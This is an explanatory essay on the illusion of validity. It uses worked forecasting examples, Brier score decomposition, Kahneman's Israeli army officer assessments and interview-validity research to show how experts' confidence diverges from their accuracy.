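# The illusion of validity: why experts' confidence can come apart from their accuracy

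## How confidence is compared with accuracy

The illusion of validity is the unjustified confidence people feel in a prediction when the evidence fits the predicted outcome well. The confidence persists even when they know that such predictions are often wrong. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) introduced the term in *On the Psychology of Prediction* and gave the example of interviewers, who feel great confidence about how a candidate will perform although they know how badly interviews predict performance. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) pointed out in *Judgment under uncertainty* that people are confident when the evidence matches the outcome they have in mind, even if that evidence is scanty, unreliable or out of date. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) traced the idea to his early work assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army and compared it to a visual illusion,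 which still looks real to a viewer who knows it is false.

Nobody can tell from a single prediction whether the confidence behind it was justified. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 90% and the day stays dry, she may have been overconfident, or this may have been one of the 10% of such days that she expected to be dry. Researchers therefore compare many predictions with their outcomes. Different measures can rank judges differently, as a small example with made-up numbers shows.

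### Two rain forecasters

Suppose it rains on half of all days in some town. Each evening, two judges state the probability of rain the next day. Judge A always says 50%. Judge B says 90% on half of the evenings and 10% on the other half. It rains after 70% of B's 90% forecasts and 30% of B's 10% forecasts, so B's calls are right 70% of the time.

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the relevant group. Here it is 50%, and A gives that figure for every case.

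Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred days an 80% chance of rain, it rains on about eighty of them. A forecaster who says "90%" when it rains 70% of the time is badly calibrated. Good calibration alone doesn't prove insight into tomorrow's weather, because a forecaster can achieve it by stating the long-run frequency of rain every day. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 real rain forecasts and found that rain fell only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecasts helped distinguish wetter days from drier ones, but the stated probabilities were too high.

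Predictive validity is the correlation between predictions and what later happens, and it runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). If we count a wet day as 1 and a dry day as 0, B's forecasts have a validity of 0.4. A's have none, because A's forecast is always the same. B's validity would still be 0.4 if B said 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, because moving all the forecasts proportionally closer to 50% doesn't change the correlation. So a researcher who knows only the predictive validity of a set of judgments can't tell whether they are overconfident.

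Validity does, however, determine how confident a judge should be. Kahneman and Tversky state the statistical rule that the less accurate predictions are, the closer they should stay to what one would have expected without the specific evidence. Predictions that follow this rule are called regressive. With a validity of 0.4, B should move 40% of the way from the base rate of 50% toward 100% or 0%, which means saying 70% or 30%. With a validity of zero, B should say 50% every night, like A.

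Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is the degree to which a judge is more confident when right than when wrong. Meteorologists usually use "resolution" to mean something slightly different, how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, and the difference matters for B.

### The Brier score

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he was worried that forecasters would shade their forecasts to suit whatever scoring system their superiors used. He wanted a score that would give them no reason to. His solution was to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), square it, and average over all the forecasts:

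Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The version here counts only the squared gap for "rain", so it runs from 0 to 1.

Squaring the gaps gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they actually believe. Kolassa notes in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that if we averaged the plain gaps instead, forecasters would do best by always saying 0% or 100%. B, for example, would average a plain gap of 0.42 by honestly saying 70% and 30%, 0.34 by saying 90% and 10%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty every night. With squared gaps, the honest forecasts do best, averaging 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the forecasts B actually makes and 0.30 for certainty.

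A's gap is 0.5 every day, so A's Brier score is 0.5², or 0.25. B's squared gap is 0.01 on 70% of days and 0.81 on the other 30%, which also averages 0.25. B therefore scores no better than A, even though only B knows anything about tomorrow's weather.

To see why, we need to split the score into parts. The standard way of doing this comes from the meteorologist Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

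Brier score = base uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Base uncertainty is the score a judge would get by stating the base rate every time. It equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it depends on the town's weather, not on either judge. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the probability a judge states and how often rain follows that forecast. It rained 70% of the time when B said 90%, and 30% of the time when B said 10%. Both differences are 0.2, so B's calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04. Discrimination is the average squared difference between those same rain frequencies and the base rate. B's frequencies of 70% and 30% are each 0.2 away from 50%, so B's discrimination is also 0.04.

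| Judge | Base uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, 90% or 10% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| B, corrected to 70% or 30% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

B's overconfidence worsens the score by exactly as much as B's knowledge improves it. The last row shows another way to calculate the same parts, from Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Calibration error is how much B's score would fall if B corrected the stated probabilities (0.25 − 0.21), and discrimination is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than the base rate (also 0.25 − 0.21).

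Merkle and Hartman (2018) observe in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that when two judges have the same score on the same events, neither can be better than the other on both calibration and discrimination. For someone who has to use the forecasts, though, poor discrimination is a much more serious failing than poor calibration. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, statisticians can always correct poor calibration afterwards, but they cannot supply missing discrimination in the same way. Anyone who has kept a record of B's forecasts can read "90%" as "70%" and make better decisions, but nobody can improve A's forecasts this way. Without a record, someone who takes B at face value will leave the umbrella at home when B gives a 10% chance of rain, and will get wet three times in ten.

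So B discriminates, in the meteorologists' sense, but is no more confident when right than when wrong. B is 90% sure of every call, whether "rain" or "dry". We can see this by scoring the event "B's call is right" instead of "it rains". The base rate of that event is 70%, so the base uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The calibration error is still 0.04 and the discrimination is now zero, so the total is 0.25 as before. B's calls are worth listening to, but B's level of confidence cannot help a listener decide which calls to trust.

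A third judge, C, is also right 70% of the time. On half of the days, C is 90% sure and is right nine times in ten. On the other half, C is guessing, says 50%, and is right half the time. C makes as many mistakes as B, but C's Brier score is 0.17, which is 0.08 better than B's. Half of that advantage comes from good calibration, which B could match by saying 70% and 30% (for a score of 0.21). The other half comes from knowing when mistakes are likely, which B cannot achieve by adjusting the stated probabilities.

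### Three kinds of overconfidence

B is overconfident in the sense that B's stated probabilities exceed B's hit rate. Psychologists have also used the word in other senses, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence in the literature.

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes that she got five of ten quiz questions right when she got three. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies looked at this.
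- Overplacement is thinking that one did better than other people when one did not, as when a student believes she came top and half the class beat her. This accounts for about 5% of the studies.
- Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's answer is right. Researchers ask for, say, the length of the Nile, and request a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains the answer. In earlier studies such ranges contained the answer less than half the time. About 31% of the studies are of this kind.

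Moore and Healy's experiment suggests that these are not symptoms of a single trait. They gave 82 participants 18 short trivia quizzes each, some easy and some very hard, and asked for a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10. They paid for these probabilities using a formula equivalent to two dollars minus the Brier score on Brier's original scale, which gave participants good reason to be honest. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores (by 0.79 of a point on average) but thought they had done worse relative to others than they really had. On easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores but thought they had done better relative to others than they really had. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they fall back on their prior expectations,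 more so when judging others than themselves.

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike, and persisted in the later rounds, after participants had seen their results many times. When participants were about 90% confident that a score fell within a range, it did so 73% of the time.

The illusion of validity is closest to overprecision, since both involve being too sure that a particular judgment is correct. Overprecision is a gap between certainty and accuracy, whatever its cause; Moore and Healy mention limits on memory as one reason people state ranges that are too narrow. The illusion of validity is a narrower idea because it also specifies that the certainty comes from the fit of the evidence and that knowing the poor record of such predictions doesn't remove it.

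Researchers often cannot separate these kinds of overconfidence. The most popular method is to ask a two-choice question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how likely the answer is to be right. Someone who is too sure of her answer has both overestimated her performance and been overprecise. B's calls of "rain" or "dry" have the same form. Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured gap between confidence and accuracy is real. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, describes critics who blamed unrepresentative questions and others who blamed random error in people's answers. He reports that some overconfidence remained after researchers had corrected the choice of questions.

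### Luck and plain error

The illusion of skill is the belief that differences in results reflect ability when they are mostly luck. Suppose a hundred people toss coins to forecast whether it will rain on each of ten days. We should expect five or six of them to get at least eight days right. A television station that hires one of those five or six as its star forecaster has fallen for the illusion of skill, even if the forecaster never felt sure about any particular day. The illusion of validity, by contrast, concerns confidence in individual predictions. The two often occur together, because a lucky record easily makes people confident, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

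A wrong prediction does not show that the forecaster was under an illusion, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong about one time in ten when she says 90%. An interviewer can also be under the illusion and still be right, if he feels certain about a candidate because of a worthless hunch and the candidate happens to do well. A good judge may be overconfident or underconfident. For example, a forecaster who said 60% whenever rain was 90% likely would still be useful once her listeners learned to adjust.

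### Two questions about an expert's confidence

Someone deciding whether to believe an expert needs to know whether the expert's confidence rises when the expert is more likely to be right, and whether it falls when the environment is unpredictable.

A judge can do well on discrimination while being overconfident on average. After taking a quiz, Moore and Healy's participants gave ranges for their own scores that were too narrow, but the ranges were still informative. The width of a person's range correlated at 0.54 with the size of the error in their estimate.

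Comparing confidence with accuracy also requires asking how predictable the event is, because no one can predict some events from the available evidence. A forecaster may be right to be more confident in some forecasts for tomorrow than in others, but then be just as confident about the same date next year, for which nobody can do better than 50%. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein came from opposing schools, but they agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that judging the likely quality of an intuition requires assessing how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

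Kahneman and Tversky had already tested how people respond when they hear that predictability is low. They gave students short personality sketches of five ninth-grade boys, supposedly now in graduate school, and asked them to rank nine fields of study by how likely each boy was to be in them. They told one group that students like themselves got about 55% of such predictions right, and told another group 27%. The average stated probability that the first choice was correct was 70% in the first group and 56% in the second. Confidence was therefore only 14 points lower in the second group, although the stated accuracy was 28 points lower, and it was still about twice the figure that group had heard. The second group's rankings were not significantly closer to the base rates of the nine fields than the first group's. An individual student might reasonably think himself better than average at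 this, but that cannot explain the high average confidence of a whole group unless many of its members disbelieved the figure. Hearing about other people's accuracy in a new task, as these students did, is also a much weaker lesson than watching one's own predictions fail.

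## Officer candidates and job interviews

Kahneman had seen his own predictions fail long before he and Tversky ran these experiments. In the mid-1950s, during his national service in the psychology branch of the Israeli army, he helped assess candidates for officer training. In his 2011 article, he described one of the tests, which came from the British army.

### The leaderless group exercise

Eight candidates who didn't know one another removed their badges of rank and put on numbered tags. The assessors told them to carry a long log to a wall about six feet high and get the whole group to the other side. If the log touched the wall or the ground, or if any of the men touched the wall, they had to say so and start again. Often some of the men held the log up at an angle while others crawled along it, and groups often failed when the last two men had to jump for the log.

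Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who tried to lead and was rebuffed, who stopped working hard after the others rejected his idea, and who berated the man whose mistake had sent everyone back to the start. They felt that the stress revealed each man's true nature. After several such tests, they discussed each candidate, graded his leadership ability and decided whether he could go on to officer training, all of which they found easy. When their observations of a candidate agreed, they were completely confident and readily declared that one man would never make it and another would be a star. If someone challenged them, they admitted that anything could happen.

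Every few months the assessors compared their grades with the judgments of the commanders at the officer school. Each time they learned that their forecasts were only a little better than guesses. This depressed them for a while, but a new group of candidates arrived the next day, and the men's characters seemed as easy to read as before. The results did not change how the assessors graded these candidates and had very little effect on their confidence.

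Kahneman's explanation is that the assessors answered an easier question than the one they were asked. The army wanted to know how a man would do in training and in combat, but they judged how he had done in about an hour on an obstacle field. The feedback gave them no reason to doubt that easier judgment, since the soldier who got his team over the wall really had led it. Kahneman came to think that accidents, such as who was standing near the wall, largely determined who led. The army also required a grade for every candidate, so the assessors could not decline to judge, even after the bad feedback.

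It was reasonable for Kahneman and his colleagues to keep ranking the candidates in the same way after they learned that their forecasts had low validity, because a man who led well was still more likely to succeed. But they should also have made less extreme forecasts and been less confident in them, and Kahneman says they did neither.

This account is one man's recollection, published more than fifty years after the events. He gives no confidence ratings from the time, so nobody can check how sure the assessors were, or whether they were surer about the candidates they judged correctly.

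### Predicted and actual grades

Kahneman and Tversky included data from the same army's Officer Selection Board in their 1973 paper. The board's experienced officers rated candidates on a seven-point scale after several days of tests and observation. For the study, they also predicted the final grade each successful candidate would get at officer school. Across more than 200 cases, the predicted grades had almost exactly the same distribution as the actual grades, and the officers predicted the top two grades exactly as often as the school awarded them. The one exception was that they predicted failure less often than it happened, which is unsurprising because they had just accepted all of these candidates.

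The officers knew of research that put the validity of their predictions at about .20 to .40. Under the rule for regressive prediction, their predicted grades should therefore have clustered around the average, with a spread only 20% to 40% that of the actual grades.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper also describes students who made the same mistake. For a master's thesis, Beyth gave statistics students accounts of single practice lessons by seven trainee teachers. Some students judged how good each lesson was, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were about as extreme as the judgments, even though much can happen in five years. In a 1972 version of the paper, Kahneman and Tversky blamed a widespread belief that any significant piece of behaviour reveals a person's essential character.

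Predictions that spread this widely lead to large errors if anyone takes them at face value. Suppose we measure grades in standard deviations. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average.) If we square the errors, as Brier did, predicting the average grade for every candidate gives an average squared error of 1. With a validity of .30, predictions spread as widely as the grades themselves give an average squared error of 1 + 1 − 2 × .30 = 1.4. So someone who ignored the officers and predicted an average grade for everyone would have made smaller errors, even though the officers knew something useful. If the officers had shrunk their predictions toward the average by the right amount, their average squared error would have been 0.91.

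Still, the 1973 paper describes this in a single paragraph, which does not report how well the officers' predictions correlated with the grades in these 200 cases. The range of .20 to .40 comes from the research that the officers had heard about. The paragraph also does not report how confident they felt. An officer who knew how many top grades the school usually gave could have made the same number of top predictions without feeling sure about any particular man. Kahneman and Tversky note that people who make many predictions and learn the outcomes tend to reproduce the overall spread. The board's data are therefore good evidence that the predictions were too extreme, but the evidence that assessors felt certain comes from Kahneman's memory.

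### Moderate or negligible validity

In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky called a validity of .20 to .40 "moderate", but the later *Conditions for intuitive expertise* and Kahneman's 2011 article both call the validity of his assessments negligible. At one point in the article he writes that the predictions were unrelated to the truth.

The two descriptions may concern different assessments. Kahneman was remembering his own work in the 1950s, while the 1973 paper concerned experienced officers and a body of research that he and Tversky did not describe further. But they could also describe the same weak relationship. If grades and ratings both follow bell curves, an assessor with a validity of .20 will pick the better of two candidates 56% of the time, and one with a validity of .40 will do so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These numbers fit Kahneman's remark that the forecasts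 beat blind guesses, but not by much.

A validity of .30 is still useful to an army with more candidates than places. The third of candidates with the highest ratings would do better than the average candidate by about a third of a standard deviation. If the forecasts were unrelated to performance, choosing the highest-rated candidates would bring no such gain. But neither a validity of .30 nor one of zero justifies the confidence that Kahneman remembers.

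### What the assessors should have predicted

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, sets out a procedure for correcting an expert's forecast. The expert chooses a class of similar cases, estimates the average and spread of outcomes in that class, and makes an intuitive forecast for the current case. The expert then estimates the correlation between such forecasts and outcomes, multiplies it by the difference between the intuitive forecast and the class average, and adds the result to the average. In the report's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the correlation is .6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + .6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

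An officer candidate rated 2 standard deviations above average is ahead of about 98% of the others. If the validity is .30, the assessors should predict that his grade will be only .30 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average.

Even this prediction is very uncertain. The spread of actual grades around it is √(1 − .30²), or about 0.95 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a trainee about whom the assessors know nothing. The rating therefore narrows the range of likely grades by only 5%. Assuming a bell curve, we can calculate the candidate's chances:

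- To finish in the top half he has to avoid falling more than 0.6 below his predicted grade. That is 0.6 ÷ 0.95 = 0.63 units of the remaining spread, which gives him a chance of about 74%.
- To get a grade as outstanding as his rating, he has to finish 1.4 above his predicted grade. That is 1.4 ÷ 0.95 = 1.47 units, which gives him a chance of about 7%.

A trainee picked at random has a 50% chance of doing better than average and a 2% chance of being a star. The rating triples the candidate's chance of being a star, but the odds are still about 13 to 1 against it. It would have been fair to say that he would probably do better than average.

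An expert who follows this procedure will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome, and might object to it for that reason. With a validity of .30, the assessors could predict a grade of 2 only for a candidate rated nearly 7 standard deviations above average, and no such candidate will ever turn up. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a fallible judge can identify a few exceptional cases in advance only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. The assessors also lose nothing by shrinking their predictions if they only have to choose people, because the man with the highest rating still has the highest prediction. The size of the prediction matters when they have to weigh it against something else, such as his school record. Kahneman and Tversky cautioned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

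### The candidates the army turned away

In Kahneman's feedback sessions, the assessors learned how accepted candidates did at officer school, but not how rejected candidates would have done, since they never went. This makes the assessors look worse than they were. If they could tell hopeless candidates from passable ones, but not passable ones from good ones, comparing only accepted candidates would miss most of the assessors' skill.

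Statisticians call this range restriction. The accepted candidates' ratings are closer together than those of the whole group, and this lowers the correlation between ratings and grades. The standard correction is

corrected validity = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the accepted candidates, and u is the spread of ratings among all candidates divided by the spread among those accepted. Suppose the board accepted the top half. The spread of ratings among the accepted would then be about 60% of the spread among everyone, so u would be about 1.67. An observed validity of .30 would become .50 ÷ 1.08, or about .46.

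That would be a substantial improvement, but it would not justify the assessors' certainty. With a validity of .46, a candidate whose rating is 2 standard deviations above average has about an 11% chance of performing at least that far above average. The example is also hypothetical, because neither Kahneman nor the 1973 paper reports what share of candidates the board accepted or whether the range of .20 to .40 already included a correction. The formula also assumes that ratings and performance have the same relationship among rejected candidates as among accepted ones. The assessors could not check this, because their feedback sessions could not show whether a man they had rejected would have succeeded.

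An accident occasionally fills this gap. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, recount that in 1979 the Texas legislature suddenly forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from interviews in which interviewers asked whatever they liked. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, these students did not differ meaningfully from those originally accepted in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours.

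### Interviews with random answers

Dana and colleagues suspected that interviewers can form a convincing impression from almost anything a candidate says or does. One of them knew a woman who arrived for a job interview thinking she was five minutes early. The panel thought she was 25 minutes late, admired her composure, and offered her the job on the spot.

To test this, they recruited 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University as interviewers and hired five others as interviewees. Each interviewer talked to one student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's earlier average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. For comparison, 68 of them also predicted the grades of a student they had not met, using only the background information.

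One group of interviewers could ask anything. The other two could ask only closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer. In one of these two groups, the interviewees answered truthfully throughout. In the other, they switched to a secret rule after a break halfway through. They said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. By this rule, the answer to "Do you work on weekends?" is yes and the answer to "Do you like your classes?" is no, whoever is answering.

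Some interviewees feared that these conversations would stop making sense, but none did. Afterwards the interviewers rated two statements from 1 (disagree) to 4 (agree).

| Type of interview | "I am able to infer a lot about this person" | Interview gave valuable information | Validity of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any questions | 2.80 | 3.12 | .29 |
| Closed questions, true answers | 2.72 | 3.00 | .20 |
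| Closed questions, random answers after the break | 2.85 | 3.31 | .42 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so there is no reason to think random answers helped. But the interviewers who received them felt they had learned as much as the other interviewers did.

The interviews also seem to have made the predictions worse. Across all three groups, predictions made after an interview had a validity of .31. When the same people predicted the grades of a student they had not met, the validity was .61. Copying down each student's earlier average would have given .65. Dana and colleagues think that irrelevant details from the interview distracted people from that average.

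The finding that interviews made predictions worse is less secure than the finding about impressions. The first experiment had only seven semester averages to predict. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight interviewees, and their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (.28) and without one (.26). Earlier grades were also less predictive for these interviewees, with a validity of .37.

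The second experiment did reproduce the result about impressions, this time with interviews in which every answer was random. Viewers of these interviews agreed as strongly as viewers of truthful ones that they could infer a lot about the person. Dana and colleagues then told the viewers that half of the interviews were random and asked which kind they had seen. Viewers recognised 29 of the 32 truthful interviews but also mistook 19 of the 32 random ones for truthful.

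These ratings measure how much people thought they had learned. Participants did not state the probability that their predictions would be close, so the experiments cannot show how overconfident they were. The experiments offer some evidence on discrimination, however. In the first, interviewers who thought they had learned more were not significantly more accurate. In the second, viewers who felt able to infer a lot about the person were less accurate. Those who thought they had received valuable information were more accurate, but their predictions still had a validity of only .29.

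Dana and colleagues also described the first experiment to another 169 students, telling them that every answer in the random interviews would be random. They asked the students which kind of interview would help them predict most accurately, and 57% ranked a random interview above no interview.

### How well interviews predict job performance

Students guessing one another's grades are not professional recruiters, and recruiters rarely have a piece of information as useful as past grades. For evidence about real hiring we can turn to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Schmidt and Hunter published the standard summary in 1998, and it gave validities of .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers in a fixed way. (Kahneman designed an early one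 for the Israeli army.)

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many such figures were too high, in large part because of how researchers had corrected for range restriction. As Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, researchers had estimated the size of the correction from studies that assessed applicants and followed up those who were hired, then applied it to all studies. But about 80% of studies test current employees, whom the employer chose by some other method. Range restriction in those studies is usually small, so the correction inflated their results. Kahneman's candidates differ because the board chose them using the ratings whose validity was in question.

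The revised estimates are .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones. Other researchers have criticised the decision to leave many studies uncorrected, mainly because of its effect on the estimates for intelligence tests. But some practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that they had never been able to reproduce the older, higher figures in their own organisations.

Validity also varies a lot around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews is above .18 in about nine settings out of ten. For unstructured interviews the corresponding figure is −.01, so they are probably worthless in some organisations.

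Assessment centres, where several assessors watch candidates do a series of exercises, are the closest modern equivalent of the Israeli board. Their estimated validity, recently updated, is .33. This is in the middle of the range the officers knew about in 1973, and it suggests that "moderate" described the validity of such boards better than "negligible" did.

The table below repeats the earlier calculation with these figures, for a candidate whom the assessors rate 2 standard deviations above average.

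| Method | Validity | Correct prediction (standard deviations above average) | Chance of top half | Chance of performing 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | 0.38 | 65% | 5% |
| Assessment centre | .33 | 0.66 | 76% | 8% |
| Structured interview | .42 | 0.84 | 82% | 10% |

Dana and colleagues cite research suggesting that human resources executives trust unstructured interviews more than other methods, even when they know that the evidence favours structured assessment. Employers may have other reasons to hold interviews, since a candidate who has met the team may be more likely to accept an offer. But this does not make interviewers' impressions more accurate.

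## Why a coherent story produces confidence

An interviewer who makes sense of random answers has imagined a person who fits them. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people make most intuitive predictions in much the same way. In their account, people form an impression from the evidence, then predict the outcome that most resembles it. They feel confident to the extent that this outcome matches the evidence better than the alternatives do. Kahneman and Tversky called this judging by representativeness.

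A judge who assesses an outcome by how well it matches the evidence never has to consider how reliable the evidence is or how common the outcome is, because neither changes the match. Both do affect her chance of being right.

Kahneman and Tversky tested the first part of the account with a sketch of a fictional student, Tom W., who was intelligent but uncreative, loved order, made corny puns and had little feeling for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical graduate student in each. A second group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the same fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two groups' average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of .97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although a third group estimated that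 humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. The psychology students made these predictions from evidence they didn't trust. Kahneman and Tversky had told them that the sketch came from projective tests (such as interpreting inkblots) taken at school, and the students guessed that predictions from such tests would be right 23% of the time.

Even worthless evidence can displace the base rate in people's judgments. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that they had drawn some descriptions from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. When the groups knew nothing about a man, they correctly put the chance that he was an engineer at 30% and 70%. One of the descriptions was of Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability whose colleagues liked him. Kahneman and Tversky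 had written it to reveal nothing about his job, but the typical answer for Dick in both groups was 50%. People didn't ignore the pool completely, since the second group's answers averaged 5 points higher than the first group's across all five descriptions, but the difference should have been far larger.

### Two tests that agree

These experiments tested people's predictions, not their confidence. To study confidence, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' college grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all four tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair, creative thinking and symbolic ability, were highly correlated, while those in the other, mental flexibility and systematic reasoning, were uncorrelated. For half of the participants, they swapped the test names between the pairs. The scores matched the stated correlations,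 so a student's two scores usually agreed in the correlated pair and often disagreed in the uncorrelated pair.

People were more confident when they predicted from the correlated tests, whatever grade they were predicting. Chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand (t = 4.80, df = 129). Kahneman and Tversky did not give the average ratings, so we can only estimate the size of the effect. If 130 people each rated both pairs, as the degrees of freedom suggest, the average difference was about 0.42 standard deviations of the differences, and roughly two-thirds of people were more confident with the correlated tests.

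They should have been less sure. Suppose each test has a validity of r, and the two tests correlate with each other at c. The best prediction from both tests together has a validity of R, where

R² = 2r² ÷ (1 + c)

The formula comes from adding the two scores together, with both scores and the grades measured in standard deviations. Each score contributes r to the sum's covariance with grades, for a total of 2r. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2c, with the 2c added because scores that rise and fall together spread the sum out more. The correlation between the sum and the grades is therefore 2r ÷ √(2 + 2c), and squaring this gives the formula.

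With r = .4, the results are as follows. The last column assumes that scores follow bell curves.

| Correlation between the tests | Validity of the two tests together | How often both scores fall on the same side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .57 | 50% |
| .4 | .48 | 63% |
| .8 | .42 | 80% |
| 1 | .40 | 100% |

When each test has a validity of .40 and the correlation between them (c) is .8, the second test adds almost nothing because it mostly repeats what the first measured. But the overlap makes the scores agree more often, and people find agreement convincing.

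Agreement can be a good reason for confidence when the sources are independent. Suppose two advisers each predict whether a company will win a lawsuit, each is right 70% of the time, and the company wins half of its lawsuits. If they form their opinions independently, they will agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 84% of the time. When they disagree, the company is equally likely to win or lose. If the second adviser copies the first, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. A client who relies on them therefore needs to know how easily they could have disagreed, which she can't learn from how well their opinions fit together.

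Even when a student's test scores really do disagree, that may be no reason to doubt a prediction based on them. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that people predict a B average more confidently for a student with two Bs than for one with an A and a C. In the standard statistical model for such predictions, which adds the scores with fixed weights, the likely error is the same for both students.

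### Confidence in extreme predictions

Kahneman and Tversky also reported that people are most confident when they predict outstanding success, less confident when they predict complete failure, and least confident when they predict a mediocre result. One reason may be that extreme evidence has to be consistent. A student can have a middling average with all middling grades or a mix of good and bad ones, but she can only have a nearly perfect average if almost every grade is excellent.

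Predictions of outstanding success are the most likely to be badly wrong if people make them as extreme as the evidence. Suppose test scores correlate .4 with grades. Students who score 0.5 standard deviations above average on the test will get grades averaging 0.2 above, so a prediction of 0.5 will be too high by an average of 0.3. Students who score 2 above average will get grades averaging 0.8 above, so a prediction of 2 will be too high by an average of 1.2. With the scatter of individual grades included, the average squared error is 0.93 for the first prediction and 2.28 for the second.

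Many people with statistical training don't expect this drop. Kahneman and Tversky told 108 psychology graduate students that someone had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that the score was the sum of the person's true IQ and a random error. They asked for a range that was 95% likely to contain the true IQ. The range should centre below 140, because someone who scores 140 is more likely to have a lower true IQ and good luck than a higher one and bad luck. Only 24 students centred their range below 140, while 73 centred it on 140 and 11 above it.

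### Strength and weight

If people judged only how well the evidence matches an outcome, they should sometimes be too cautious, because reliable evidence can look unimpressive. Tversky and his former student Dale Griffin developed this idea in a draft paper, which Tversky included in *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a report to the US Air Force. They distinguished the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it looks, from its weight, which is how reliable or plentiful it is. In a letter of recommendation, for example, the strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and the weight depends on how well the writer knows the candidate. Tversky and Griffin proposed that people give too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

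In one study, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of 12 series of spins, each with more heads than tails, and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose estimates were closest to the correct answers won $20.

The correct answer depends only on how many more heads there are than tails. A head is 1.5 times as likely if the coin favours heads as it is if the coin favours tails (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three spins give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads and seven tails also give 77%, because there are again three more heads than tails.

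| Spins | Heads | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| 9 | 6 | 67% | 77% | 67% |
| 17 | 10 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 7 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 17 | 11 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 33 | 19 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students were overconfident after three heads in three spins and much too cautious after ten heads in seventeen. They were even more cautious after 19 heads in 33, although this is better evidence than three out of three. Tversky and Griffin calculated that strength influenced the answers almost six times as much as weight did, when the two should have had equal influence.

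In six of these eight cases, the median answer is within about three points of the share of heads. It falls short only when every spin came up heads, perhaps because the students knew they couldn't be certain. The students may simply have reported the proportion they saw. The draft mentions earlier evidence that people do this, but it doesn't explain why strength counts for more than weight. The experiment was also small, and it used an unfamiliar puzzle that few people could calculate the answer to.

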